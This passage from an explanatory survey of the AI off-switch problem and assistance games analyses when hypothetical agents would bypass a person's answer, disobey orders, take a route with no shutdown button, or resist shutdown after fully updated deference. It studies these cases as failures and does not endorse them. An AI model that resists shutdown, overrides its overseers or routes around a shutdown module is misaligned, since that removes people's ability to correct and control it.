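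- $e_+$ and $e_-$, the average of $U$ in each of these cases, so that $e_-$ is negative;
- $r_+$ and $r_-$, the probability that the person answers correctly in each case.

If the agent asks, a good action goes ahead only when she answers correctly, and a harmful one only when she answers wrongly. The expected utilities are therefore

$$\text{act: } p_+e_+ + p_-e_-, \qquad \text{ask: } p_+r_+e_+ + p_-(1-r_-)e_-,$$

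and acting is better than asking when

$$p_+(1-r_+)e_+ + p_-r_-e_- > 0.$$

The first term is the good that wrong refusals would prevent, and the second, which is negative, is the harm that correct refusals would prevent. The version printed by Wängberg and colleagues omits part of the first term, so it can never be positive and would imply that no agent ever gains by bypassing anyone.

An agent that is inclined to act has reason to bypass the person only if she might refuse good actions. If she approves every good action, $r_+$ is 1 and the condition for bypassing her fails, even if she also approves most harmful ones, because she would still stop a few of them and asking her has no downside. For an agent that is inclined to switch itself off, the risk is that she may approve a harmful action, which can make asking worse than doing nothing.

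The five numbers are less general than Wängberg and colleagues suggest, because their formula assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the action is good or harmful, not on how good or harmful it is. Suppose a good action is equally likely to be worth 2 or 98, and the person refuses half of those worth 2 and none of those worth 98. Then $r_+$ is 0.75 and $e_+$ is 50, so their formula values a good action at 37.5 when the agent asks, but the correct value is 49.5. A noisily rational person makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake, so the formula undervalues asking her. The formula is correct for any pattern of mistakes if each answer is weighted by the utility at stake.

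Wängberg and colleagues keep their analysis within standard game theory by treating a person who makes a mistake as a rational player with the opposite utility function. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that people don't try to minimise their own utility. This is a fair criticism of the psychology, but it doesn't change the calculations, because when there are only two possible answers, the wrong one always has lower utility. Benavoli and colleagues also object that the agent in the 2017 model never learns the person's preferences.

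In their own model, the person first compares pairs of options. In one example, she compares risottos that differ only in the amount of butter. The agent uses her comparisons to estimate her utility for every amount and how uncertain it still is. It then considers a new recipe and can make it, ask her, or stay with the recipe she already uses. If it asks, she compares the two recipes, judging each with some random error.

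Let μ and σ now be the mean and standard deviation of the agent's belief about how much better the new recipe is, and let τ be the standard deviation of the error in her comparison. With $s = \sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$, their expected payoffs give

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2}{s}\,\varphi(\mu/s) - |\mu|\,\Phi(-|\mu|/s).$$

This is Theorem 2 for a person with normally distributed errors, and when τ is 0 it becomes the formula for a rational person. If μ and σ are both 1, Δ is 0.083 when τ is 0, 0.054 when τ is 0.5, and −0.020 when τ is 1.

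Benavoli and colleagues conclude that when the person makes errors, the agent must be uncertain for asking to be its best choice, but uncertainty alone is not enough. The same holds in a variant where she makes no random errors but can't tell two recipes apart when their utilities are close. They advise against building an agent that estimates a person's utility with a model, such as a neural network, that gives no measure of uncertainty. Such an agent would treat its best guess as certain, and would do worse by asking anyone who sometimes makes mistakes.

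### How often an answer can be wrong

Neth considers an agent that doubts whether the answers it receives reflect the person's real preferences. The agent might mishear her, or she might be lying, deceiving herself or misleading it for strategic reasons. In Neth's version of the game, the answer is wrong with probability ε however much the action is worth, so wrong answers are just as likely when more is at stake.

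Neth applies this to the hotel with utilities from −10 to 90, where booking at once is worth 40. With probability 0.9 the booking is good, worth 45 on average, and she approves it with probability 1 − ε. With probability 0.1 it is bad, worth −5 on average, and she approves it with probability ε. Asking is therefore worth

$$0.9 \times 45\,(1-\varepsilon) - 0.1 \times 5\,\varepsilon = 40.5 - 41\varepsilon.$$

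This drops below 40 when ε exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. If Alice answers wrongly more often than that, the agent does better to book without asking her.

At exactly the same error rate, her no stops changing the agent's mind. The probability of a no, multiplied by the expected utility of the booking after a no, is

$$P(\text{no})\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{no}] = 0.9 \times 45\,\varepsilon - 0.1 \times 5\,(1-\varepsilon) = 41\varepsilon - 0.5,$$

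which is positive when ε is above 0.5/41. At an error rate of 2%, Alice says no with probability 0.116. After hearing it, the agent is still about 84% sure that the booking would be bad for her, but expects it to be worth 2.8 on average, because good bookings are worth so much more than bad ones cost. It would book if it were free to do so.

The tolerable error rate varies greatly with the agent's belief. When both kinds of mistake are equally likely, they reduce the incentive to ask by ε times the average size of $U$, ignoring its sign:

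$$\Delta = \Delta_{\text{rational}} - \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}|U|.$$

| Agent's belief about $U$ | Best without asking | Asking someone who is always right | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| 10 with probability 0.99, −500 with probability 0.01 | 4.9 | 9.9 | 34% |
| Uniform from −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| Uniform from −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

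For a uniform belief from −*l* to *h*, with *l* no larger than *h*, the threshold is $l^2/(l^2+h^2)$. Neth notes that for any error rate above zero, one can make the agent confident enough to stop asking. The table supports this, but high confidence alone doesn't stop an agent from asking. An agent that is 99% sure an action is good will still ask a person who answers wrongly one time in three, if it thinks the action could be disastrous in the remaining 1% of cases.

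If the agent sometimes mishears Alice and the errors are independent, it can ask three times and go with the majority answer, which cuts an error rate of 2% to about 0.12%. That is low enough to make asking worthwhile in Neth's example, as long as asking the extra questions has almost no downside. Repetition doesn't help if Alice is lying or deceiving herself, because she would probably give the same wrong answer each time.

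A designer might also program the agent to assume that people never give misleading answers. Neth doubts that this is feasible, and points out that such an agent would do badly at tasks that require an accurate picture of human psychology, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy. People would therefore be unlikely to use it for anything important.

### Wanting to know without wanting to obey

The agent in Neth's example maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule, so Good's theorem applies to it. It still refuses to ask a person who gives the wrong answer 2% of the time, because it would have to follow the answer.

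Suppose it had a further option, to hear her answer and then decide for itself. At an error rate of 2%, the three options compare as follows:

- Booking at once is worth 40.
- Asking and obeying is worth 40.5 − 0.82 = 39.68.
- Listening and then deciding is worth 40, because the agent will book whatever she says.

At an error rate of 1%, asking and obeying is worth 40.09. Listening and then deciding is worth the same, because the agent would follow her answer anyway. The two values differ only when the agent would overrule her.

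Neth's example shows where the analogy between asking and free information fails. Good's theorem gives an agent reason to listen to people, but no reason to give up the power to override them. Neth calls an agent that listens and then ignores the answer "cold comfort".

### Agents that would rather not know

Neth also argues that some agents would turn down free information, and so might not even want to listen. Good's theorem depends on assumptions about how an agent reasons, and Neth gives reasons AI agents might not meet them.

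A designer might want an agent to give extra weight to the worst possible outcome, as many people do. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, an agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each successive improvement in utility, multiplied by a function $r$ of the probability of doing at least that well. This is ordinary expected utility when $r(x) = x$, while $r(x) = x^2$ gives less weight to improvements and therefore more to the worst outcome.

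Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, describe an agent of this kind that prefers not to learn something. It holds one of 100 lottery tickets and can choose a sure $1,000 or a gamble. The gamble pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on all the others. Taking utility as equal to money and $r(x) = x^2$, the gamble is worth

$$0.99^2 \times 1000 + 0.10^2 \times 1000 = 990.1,$$

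so the agent prefers the sure $1,000. If it first learned that its ticket was between 1 and 11, the gamble would be worth $(10/11)^2 \times 2000$, or about 1,653, and it would gamble. If it learned that its ticket was above 11, the choice would make no difference. Finding out therefore amounts to accepting a gamble that it currently ranks below the sure thing, and it would rather not know. Buchak explains such cases in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) by the risk of misleading evidence, which can outweigh the likely benefit of evidence that isn't misleading.

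An agent may also have too little information to settle on precise probabilities, and so work with a set of them instead. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, imagine two urns with ten marbles each. There are ten black and ten white marbles in all, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss selects an urn, and the agent can bet on a marble drawn from it, winning 3 if it is black and losing 1 if it is white. The chance of black is ½, so the bet is worth 1. Once the agent learns which urn the coin selected, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. An agent that always chooses the option with the best worst-case expected utility would then refuse the bet and get 0. If it foresaw this, it would pay nearly 1 not to be told which urn was selected.

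Bradley and Steele blame the decision rule and favour a more permissive one, which excludes an option only if some other option is better under every probability in the set. This rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid free information, but it sometimes allows this, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will want to hear a person's answer.

Even an ordinary expected-utility maximiser may distrust its own future reasoning. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth stresses that Good's proof requires the agent to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, not just to do so. Such certainty is hard to justify for any physical system, since it could always malfunction. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a real agent could at best approximate it.

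Neth describes a race between two horses, A and B, that are equally likely to win. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2, so without more information it is best not to bet. A weather report would raise one horse's chance to ¾, making a bet on it worth $0.25 on average, and a bet on the other horse worth −$1.25. If the agent thinks there is a probability *q* that it will misread the report and back the wrong horse, listening is worth 0.25 − 1.5*q* dollars, and the agent should refuse to hear the report if *q* is above one sixth.

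None of this would stop an agent from asking in the original off-switch game, where the person is always right and her answer is binding. Asking always gives the larger of $U$ and 0, so the agent loses nothing even if it gives risk special weight or has imprecise probabilities. Doubts about its own updating don't matter either, because it only has to do what she says. Neth's argument applies when answers can mislead or when the agent decides for itself after hearing them, and Neth acknowledges in a footnote that much depends on whether the answer is binding.

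Giving extra weight to bad outcomes can also make an agent more willing to ask. With $r(x) = x^2$ and the hotel worth between −10 and 90, booking at once has a risk-weighted value of 23.3, and asking someone who is always right has a value of 24.3. The agent would still ask Alice if her error rate were below about 2%, compared with 1.2% for an agent that maximises expected utility, because even an imperfect Alice would stop most of the bad bookings. This rule removes the guarantee, but it doesn't generally make agents harder to stop.

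### The agent's prior

If a person's answers are unreliable, perhaps an agent shouldn't always defer to them. A self-driving car, for example, shouldn't obey a toddler. An agent seems to be doing its job when it bypasses a person because her no is probably a mistake, or because a mistaken no would be very harmful.

Neth accepts that the agent is rational by its own standards, and that its behaviour looks acceptable from outside if its prior is reasonable. But with a strange prior, the same reasoning can lead to very bad decisions. The off-switch game was meant to help designers who can't write down the right utility function, and Neth suspects that the right prior over utility functions is just as hard to write down. Designers don't need the right prior if the person is always right, because an agent that thinks both harm and benefit are possible will ask. Once the person can be wrong, whether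 the agent asks depends on the exact probabilities in its prior.

The two hotel examples show how much a wrong belief can matter. Suppose the correct belief about the hotel is uniform from −40 to 60, but the designers have given the agent a belief that is uniform from −10 to 90. Alice's answers are wrong 2% of the time. The agent calculates that booking without asking her is better by 0.32. Under the correct belief, booking at once is worth 10 and asking is worth 17.48. The agent books without asking because it underestimates the harm it could do, which leaves her about 7.5 worse off on average.

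Neth gives a higher-stakes example from Russell's *Human Compatible*. An agent has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. It is quite confident that people would accept this but not quite sure that their answer would reflect their real preferences, so it goes ahead without asking. Neth argues that even if such cases are rare, a single one could be irreversible, and that people often send misleading signals about what they want.

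The example shows that deference isn't guaranteed, but the likelihood of such a failure depends on the agent's prior. An agent that saw even a small chance that a permanently orange sky would be a catastrophe would, like the agent in the table that fears a loss of 500, ask even if a third of the answers were wrong. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise makes deference conditional on the agent having well-calibrated uncertainty about its objective and on people's interventions being rational enough to be informative. For an agent to defer, designers need to make sure it doesn't underestimate how badly its actions could turn out, but they don't need to know exactly what people value.

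## Errors in the agent's model of human values

An agent with a strange prior can still learn what a person wants, as long as the prior gives some probability to her true utility function. If it gives none, the probability stays at zero whatever the evidence, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. This is misspecification, an error in the agent's model of the person. Designers can cause it by leaving out something she cares about, or by making a mistake in the code that turns her preferences into numbers.

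### Orders that the agent may refuse

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied misspecification in a supervision game with repeated rounds. In each round, a person orders an agent to take one of several actions, and the agent then takes whichever action it judges best. Unlike in the off-switch game, the person's orders are not binding.

Each action $a$ has a list of features $\phi(a)$, such as a hotel's price and its distance from the station. The action is worth $\theta \cdot \phi(a)$, where the weights θ measure how much each feature matters to the person. Only the person knows θ. The rounds are independent, so nothing the agent does in one round changes the options in the next. The person is noisily rational, meaning she orders action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\theta \cdot \phi(a)/\beta}$.

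Let $o_n$ be the order in round $n$ and $a_n$ the action the agent takes. Milli and colleagues define two quantities:

$$\text{obedience} = P(a_n = o_n), \qquad \text{autonomy advantage} = \mathbb{E}[\theta\cdot\phi(a_n) - \theta\cdot\phi(o_n)].$$

The autonomy advantage is the extra reward from the agent's own choice, compared with following the order. A blindly obedient agent has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of 0. An agent can have a positive autonomy advantage only if it sometimes disobeys.

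The optimal agent computes its posterior over θ from all the orders so far and takes the action that is best for the average θ. If its model of the person is correct, its autonomy advantage is never negative, because it can always follow the order instead.

This agent obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. Each order from a rational person rules out every θ for which some other action would have been better. Her latest order is therefore the best action for every θ that the agent still thinks possible, and for their average. If she makes mistakes and the agent's prior allowed for the true θ, the agent eventually learns θ well enough to recognise her mistakes, and from then on it corrects them.

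Obedience therefore falls as the agent learns. Suppose a person with a β of 2 chooses between two actions, one worth 2 more to her than the other. She orders the better one 73% of the time. An agent that has learned θ takes the better one every time, so its obedience is 73% and its autonomy advantage is 0.27 × 2 = 0.54 per round. If her β were 4, she would order the better action only 62% of the time, and the advantage would be about 0.76. A less rational person has more to gain from an agent that disobeys, although the agent takes longer to learn from her orders.

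Milli and colleagues conclude that an agent that obeys blindly gives up any chance of doing better than the person would by herself. But this assumes that the agent has the right model of her.

### Missing and surplus features

Milli and colleagues simulated the game with 10 actions and 10 features in each round and a β of 2, drawing the person's weights and the actions' features from standard normal distributions. The agent estimated θ by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that made the person's orders so far most probable, and took the best action for those weights. Maximum likelihood takes less computation than the full posterior. With the right features, the agent's autonomy advantage was positive and rose to its maximum, while its obedience fell until it followed only the optimal orders.

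They then changed the number of features in the agent's model. An agent with missing features was less obedient than it should have been. Its autonomy advantage could be negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a blindly obedient agent. An agent with extra features that didn't matter to the person was more obedient than one with the correct model. Its advantage stayed positive and still reached the maximum.

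A hotel example shows how a missing feature causes harm. Every week Alice chooses between a cheap hotel and an expensive one. The cheap one saves her money worth 10 units of utility, but one week in four it is noisy, which lowers her utility by 30. She is perfectly rational, so she orders the expensive hotel in the noisy weeks and the cheap one in the others.

An agent whose model includes price but not noise sees Alice choose the cheap hotel 75% of the time under conditions that look identical to it. The maximum-likelihood explanation is that she prefers cheap hotels and makes a mistake one week in four. The agent therefore books the cheap hotel every week to correct what it takes to be her mistakes. Its obedience is 75% when it should be 100%, and its autonomy advantage is −20 × ¼ = −5 per week. More data makes this worse, because the agent becomes more certain that Alice prefers cheap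 hotels and makes mistakes.

Surplus features have the opposite effect. Suppose the agent's model includes the colour of the lobby, which Alice doesn't care about. If she orders the wrong hotel by mistake and it happens to have a blue lobby, the agent may conclude that she likes blue and follow the order. Over many orders, her choices prove unrelated to blue, and the estimated weight on it approaches zero. The agent learns more slowly but still ends up with an accurate estimate of her preferences. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

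### Why a wrong β can be harmless

The agent may also be wrong about how error-prone the person is. Milli and colleagues proved that this doesn't affect what a maximum-likelihood agent does. The probability of the orders $o_1, \dots, o_n$ is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\theta\cdot\phi(o_i)/\beta}}{\sum_a e^{\theta\cdot\phi(a)/\beta}},$$

which depends on θ and β only through the ratio θ/β. If the agent believes that β is 4 when it is really 2, its estimate of every weight is twice what it would otherwise have been. Doubling all the weights doubles the value of every action and leaves their order unchanged, so the agent makes the same choices.

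The optimal agent doesn't have this protection, because its prior over θ stays fixed when β changes. If it greatly overestimates how often the person makes mistakes, it gives her orders too little weight and stays too close to its prior. If it treats her as nearly infallible, it reads too much into each order.

The maximum-likelihood agent is robust, but it keeps a single best guess about human values instead of a distribution, so it would gain nothing by asking in the off-switch game.

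Later work extends the result about β to tasks where each action affects what happens next. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, report that an agent that assumes the person is noisily rational will rank all policies correctly no matter how wrong its β is. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the condition that the rescaled weights must still lie within the range the agent allows. By contrast, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that an agent that assumes the person is optimal has no such guarantee, whatever the kind of misspecification.

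But Skalse and Abate also found that tiny errors elsewhere in the model can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. One example is an error in the discount rate γ on later rewards. For any function Φ of the state, adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ never changes which policy is best, because over time these terms cancel and leave only a constant. The agent can't detect them in a person's behaviour, and normally has no need to. But if the agent's γ differs even slightly from hers, terms that cancel under her rate don't quite cancel under the agent's. Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, the remainder can outweigh her real preferences. The same can happen if the agent is slightly wrong about how actions change the world.

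These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible reward functions might avoid some of them. They don't arise in Milli and colleagues' simplified game, where the rounds are independent. But most real tasks lack that independence, and Skalse and Abate think that any model of human behaviour will always be at least slightly misspecified.

### Detecting that something is missing

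An agent that knew it was missing a feature could fall back on obedience. Milli and colleagues propose detecting this in a trial period, based on how a maximum-likelihood agent treats the first order it receives. With only one order to explain, the agent will choose weights that make that order the best action, if any such weights exist, so a refusal suggests that a feature is missing. The agent also needs a generous limit on the size of the weights, since otherwise larger weights would always fit better and the estimate would never settle. An agent that uses its full posterior, by contrast, may refuse a sensible first order because its prior favors a different action.

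Some orders call for an action that isn't the best under any weights. Suppose an agent's model includes only price and room size. Alice can choose a cheap hotel with small rooms, an expensive one with large rooms, or one exactly halfway between them in both respects. Whatever her weights, the model values the middle hotel at the average of the other two, so it can't be better than both. If she orders the agent to book it because it is the only quiet one, the agent refuses, even though this is her first order.

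During the trial period, the agent obeys every order and checks whether each one, taken by itself, could have been the best choice under some set of weights. If nearly all the orders pass, the agent starts to choose for itself. Otherwise it stays obedient. In the simulations, a trial of ten orders gave a higher autonomy advantage than no trial when features were missing, and did no harm in the long run when none were missing.

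The test is easy to pass because it checks each order separately. In the example with the noisy weeks, an order for the cheap hotel fits a preference for low prices and an order for the expensive one fits a preference for high prices. Both orders pass, although they contradict each other. The simulated agent should also pass if it lacks just one of its ten features, so the test can detect missing features only when two or more are missing. Ten actions with nine random features are the corners of a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, and each corner is the best action for some set of weights.

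In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that uses all the evidence together to estimate the person's noise level separately for each possible θ. If her behaviour looks very noisy under every θ, she probably cares about something outside the model. They point out that ordinary value uncertainty doesn't help here, because the agent only compares its hypotheses with one another and doesn't check whether any of them is right.

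They tried this on a robot arm carrying a cup. In one example, a person pushed the arm to keep the cup upright, but the agent's model included only the cup's distance from the table. An agent with a fixed noise level inferred that she cared about that distance, and its movements began to oscillate. An agent that estimated the noise level concluded that it didn't understand her, and changed its behaviour much less. This kept it from learning a false preference, but it still didn't know that she wanted the cup upright.

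How an agent should respond once it notices the problem depends on the situation. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task with someone could stop and ask for clarification, while one that works near a person might discard corrections it can't explain and carry on. Discarding a correction would be dangerous if it were an order to stop. Milli and colleagues' agent does the safer thing and obeys when it finds it can't explain its orders.

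A feature may also be in the model but badly taught. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might focus on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, tells the person which ones it is unsure about, and requests new demonstrations. In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot discards what it had inferred about those features, shows her pairs of movements that differ in them, and asks her to choose one from each pair. In simulations, this beat a standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. Both methods start from a list of candidate features, so the robot can't ask about anything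 not on it.

### A sign error

Carey built a series of small games to show that an agent with a faulty reward function may have no reason to obey a shutdown order. The agent chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The true value of the risky action is 2 − 52θ, where θ is a preference that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With probability 0.1, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign.

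| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, value to the faulty agent | 2 | 54 |

The agent has the correct prior over θ and updates it by Bayes' rule, but it doesn't know that its reward function might contain an error. When the error is present, the risky action looks better to the agent than the safe one for both values of θ, so it takes the risky action whatever the person orders.

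The error and the harmful preference are independent, so they occur together with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The loss of 50 therefore contributes −2.5 to the expected value. Even if the person gets 2 whenever θ is 0, and 1 whenever θ is 1 and the agent has no error, the total is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 2.5 = −1.05. She would do better not to switch the agent on.

Adding a shutdown order worth 0 doesn't change this. The faulty agent expects carrying on to be worth at least 2, so it ignores the order. It is uncertain about θ but certain that the action is good, like the agent in the off-switch game that thinks a hotel could be worth anything from 0 to 200. Interpreting her orders correctly can even make the agent's behavior worse. If her order to take the safe action convinces it that θ is 1, it becomes more eager to take the risky action, which it now values at 54.

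Carey invented the numbers, and whether the game is worth playing depends on them. With the same payoffs, it would be worth playing if the probability of the error were below about 6%. But one example is enough, because the argument is meant to refute a general guarantee. The argument also doesn't depend on this particular error. Carey notes that a wrong prior could cause the same failure, and that a wrong discount rate could cause a related one.

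Milli and colleagues' trial period would probably catch this error if the game were repeated, since no θ in the faulty model can explain an order to take the safe action. Carey gives a case that the trial would miss. Suppose the person repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but the agent's model treats the two as the same action, and the agent always performs the bad one when it chooses for itself. The agent predicts her orders perfectly during the trial, then performs the bad action every time afterwards. If the good action was shutting down, the agent will ignore shutdown orders once the trial ends.

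### Hard-coded shutdown

Carey's next agent must shut down when told to, whatever its reward function recommends. Shutdown is now an override, and the agent's judgement controls only the rest of its behaviour. The person can order the safe action and then, if the agent heads for the risky one anyway, order it to shut down. An agent without the error takes the safe action and earns 1, and a faulty agent ends up switched off and earns 0. The expected value is

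$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9.$$

She could do even better by allowing the risky action whenever θ is 0, which would raise the expected value to 1.45. But even the simpler strategy turns an expected loss into an expected gain, without anyone having to find the error.

The override stops working if the agent can avoid the point where the person can give the order. Carey adds a third action that leads to the same payoff by a route with no shutdown button, and the faulty agent takes it. The agent believes the person would only order a shutdown by mistake. It puts the chance of a mistake below 1%, but even that risk is worth avoiding because the detour doesn't reduce the payoff. The loss of 50 therefore returns, contributing −2.5 as before.

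Rewarding the agent for shutting down doesn't solve this. In one version, Carey gives the agent a reward of 100 for shutting down, and it shuts down whether or not its reward function contains the error, so the person gets nothing. Carey's fragile version of indifference doesn't solve it either.

Carey concludes that shutdown shouldn't depend on the whole reward function and prior being correct. It would be better to rely on a small module that watches for shutdown orders and overrides everything else, with code simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously. The rest of the agent would need to have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it, even if the agent's prior, reward function or set of actions is wrong.

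### Could a richer model prevent the error?

Defenders of assistance games can reply that Carey's agent fails because its model is too narrow. If it had considered that its formula might contain a sign error, the shutdown order would have been evidence of one. Suppose the faulty agent gives a 1% probability to the correct formula and 99% to its own. Before hearing from the person, it expects the risky action to be worth about 27.5. It also expects her to order a shutdown if the action would harm her, and otherwise only by mistake, with probability 1 in 300 (an error rate of 1% spread over three possible orders). If she orders a shutdown, the probability that its formula is wrong and θ is 1 rises from 0.5% to about 60%. The expected value of carrying on falls to about −19, so the agent shuts down.

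In this calculation, any doubt above roughly 0.4% is enough. The designers only have to include the correct formula, even if they don't know which one it is and consider it unlikely. This supports Milli and colleagues' advice to err on the side of a more complex model. It also partly answers a question that Benavoli and colleagues leave open, whether designers can choose priors that favour deferring to people.

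In the discussion under *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter points out that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, and that the researchers who proposed assistance games never claimed to have solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. Another lists standard remedies for misspecification: using models that can grow more complex as data comes in, updating more cautiously than Bayes' rule when the model may be wrong, and including many different models. The opposing view is that nobody can eliminate misspecification, so agents need to be robust to the errors that remain, possibly by staying uncertain about how people behave as well as about what they want.

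The defence seems right about errors that the designers have thought of, but it is much weaker for others. Carey argues that an agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is computationally intractable, and that designers would therefore need approximations that are also free of serious bugs. Giving the agent more hypotheses about θ also wouldn't fix some bugs, such as code that picks the smallest expected utility instead of the largest.

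A richer model can also make mistakes harder to notice. Bobu and colleagues warn that a more flexible model can explain almost any single instruction tolerably well, so the agent may mistake a missing feature for slight noise. It would need many varied instructions before it became clear that no hypothesis fits them all. That is acceptable if early mistakes do little harm, but Carey's game allows only one instruction.

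Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, agree with Carey that reward uncertainty is not a full solution to corrigibility. They recommend testing other mechanisms and running experiments to find the balance between deference and autonomy that best limits the rare but severe harms of misspecification.

Carey's module would still work after many errors that would cause an agent relying on uncertainty alone to fail, because a bug elsewhere can't make the module misread an order. But the module only helps if the agent neither removes nor avoids it, and an agent with a faulty reward function may have reason to do either. Making sure it has no such reason is the shutdown problem again. Carey thinks a system meeting these conditions is quite feasible within the assistance-game framework, but doesn't describe one.

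## Agents that finish learning or influence what they are told

An agent with a correct model may still stop asking once it has learned enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn in their conclusion that an agent with a source of information besides the person's answer might disable its off switch, learn from that source, and then decide whether to act.

In the first hotel example, where the booking is worth between −40 and 60, the agent gains nothing by learning the exact value from Alice's old travel reviews and then choosing, rather than asking her, if she is rational. Both options are worth 18. But if 2% of her answers are wrong, asking is worth only about 17.5, while using the reviews is still worth 18. With several hotels to choose from, the agent gains more from the reviews, because it can learn about all the hotels from them and her answer covers only one.

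### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on the shutdown problem, turned this into a general objection to value uncertainty in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital. In the article's example, an agent thinks that one of three utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$, is right, and considers them equally likely. No single outcome does well under all three. The agent also believes that people know which function is right and would achieve fairly good outcomes under it if left to themselves. It has started to act mostly on $U_1$ when it sees its programmers approach the off switch. It concludes that $U_1$ is wrong and gives the other two a probability of ½ each.

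Yudkowsky's example uses symbols, but numbers are easier to follow. Suppose the agent can achieve 100 under any one function by optimising it, but the result is worth 0 under the others. It can also compromise and achieve 50 under both $U_2$ and $U_3$. If it shuts down, people will achieve 60 under the right function.

| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Keep optimising $U_1$ | 0 |
| Switch to $U_2$, or to $U_3$ | 50 |
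| Compromise between $U_2$ and $U_3$ | 50 |
| Shut down and leave it to people | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which function is right, then optimise it | up to 100 |

Without the last option, the agent shuts down, even though it is much better than people at optimising. The case for shutting down gets stronger as the agent considers more functions. With ten equally likely functions, a compromise would be worth only 10 under each, so people would only have to do better than that. This argument only works if people are reasonably effective. If the only candidates are paperclips and staples, filling half the universe with each is probably better than anything people would do.

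The last option changes the result. If the agent expects to identify the right function with probability *q*, and learning doesn't reduce the payoff, this option is worth 100*q*, so it beats shutting down whenever *q* is above 0.6. Adding candidate functions doesn't change this as long as the agent can still identify the right one from the evidence.

The agent has a reason to resist shutdown even before it has learned anything, as long as it foresees that it will learn. Once it has gathered all the evidence worth gathering, it has no further reason to defer. It averages over any uncertainty that no observation can resolve and behaves as though it had a fixed utility function, which Yudkowsky calls *T*. It would also resist edits to its prior, since a different prior would lead it to something other than *T*.

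Trying to prevent this by making the agent believe that it can't learn the right function by watching people would also remove its reason to shut down. The agent was willing to shut down only because it expected people to choose different actions, better suited to whichever function was right, and those choices would reveal the function. If people would do the same thing in every case, the agent could do that itself, or something better, and would have no reason to leave it to them.

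Yudkowsky would like an agent that takes an attempted shutdown as a sign that its own reasoning will end in the wrong place, however much evidence it considers. But an ordinary agent would treat the attempt as more evidence, take it into account, and then trust its new conclusion. Yudkowsky compares this to a problem in decision theory called Death in Damascus. Someone must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told them that whichever they choose will be wrong. Some nonstandard decision theories can represent this situation, but it is unclear whether any of them would produce an agent that lets people stop it.

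### If the final belief is right, and if it is wrong

Suppose the agent avoids shutdown and correctly learns that $U_2$ is the right function. It then achieves 100 for people who would have achieved 60 without it, so its resistance was in their interest. Yudkowsky accepts this. If anyone knew how to write a prior that reliably led to people's true values, they could build an agent with that prior and let it work. The agent would even be cautious while learning, once it knew that the world is fragile and that waiting would help.

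Now suppose that none of the three functions was the right one. The agent becomes sure of $U_2$ and then produces an outcome worth −1,000 to people. It still calculates 100 for carrying on and 60 for shutting down, so it has the same reasons to resist as before.

Scott Alexander's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) illustrates the second case with an agent that is certain people want a universe full of paperclips in their favourite colour, but doesn't know which colour that is. When people try to switch it off and point out that it might choose the wrong colour, it asks them for their favourite. They answer red, and it kills them all and makes red paperclips. Like the agent in *Corrigibility* that compares opiates with stimulants, it asks a sensible question about a detail of a disastrous goal.

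Defenders of value uncertainty have a good reply. They agree that giving the true utility function a prior probability of zero, as the example does, is fatal. But if the prior includes the true function and the agent's other beliefs are sound, the agent resists shutdown only when doing so leaves people better off. On this view, the problem of fully updated deference is mostly a problem of misspecification. A second difficulty is that developers may select AI systems more for effective action than for accurate beliefs, so an agent with well-calibrated uncertainty might struggle to compete.

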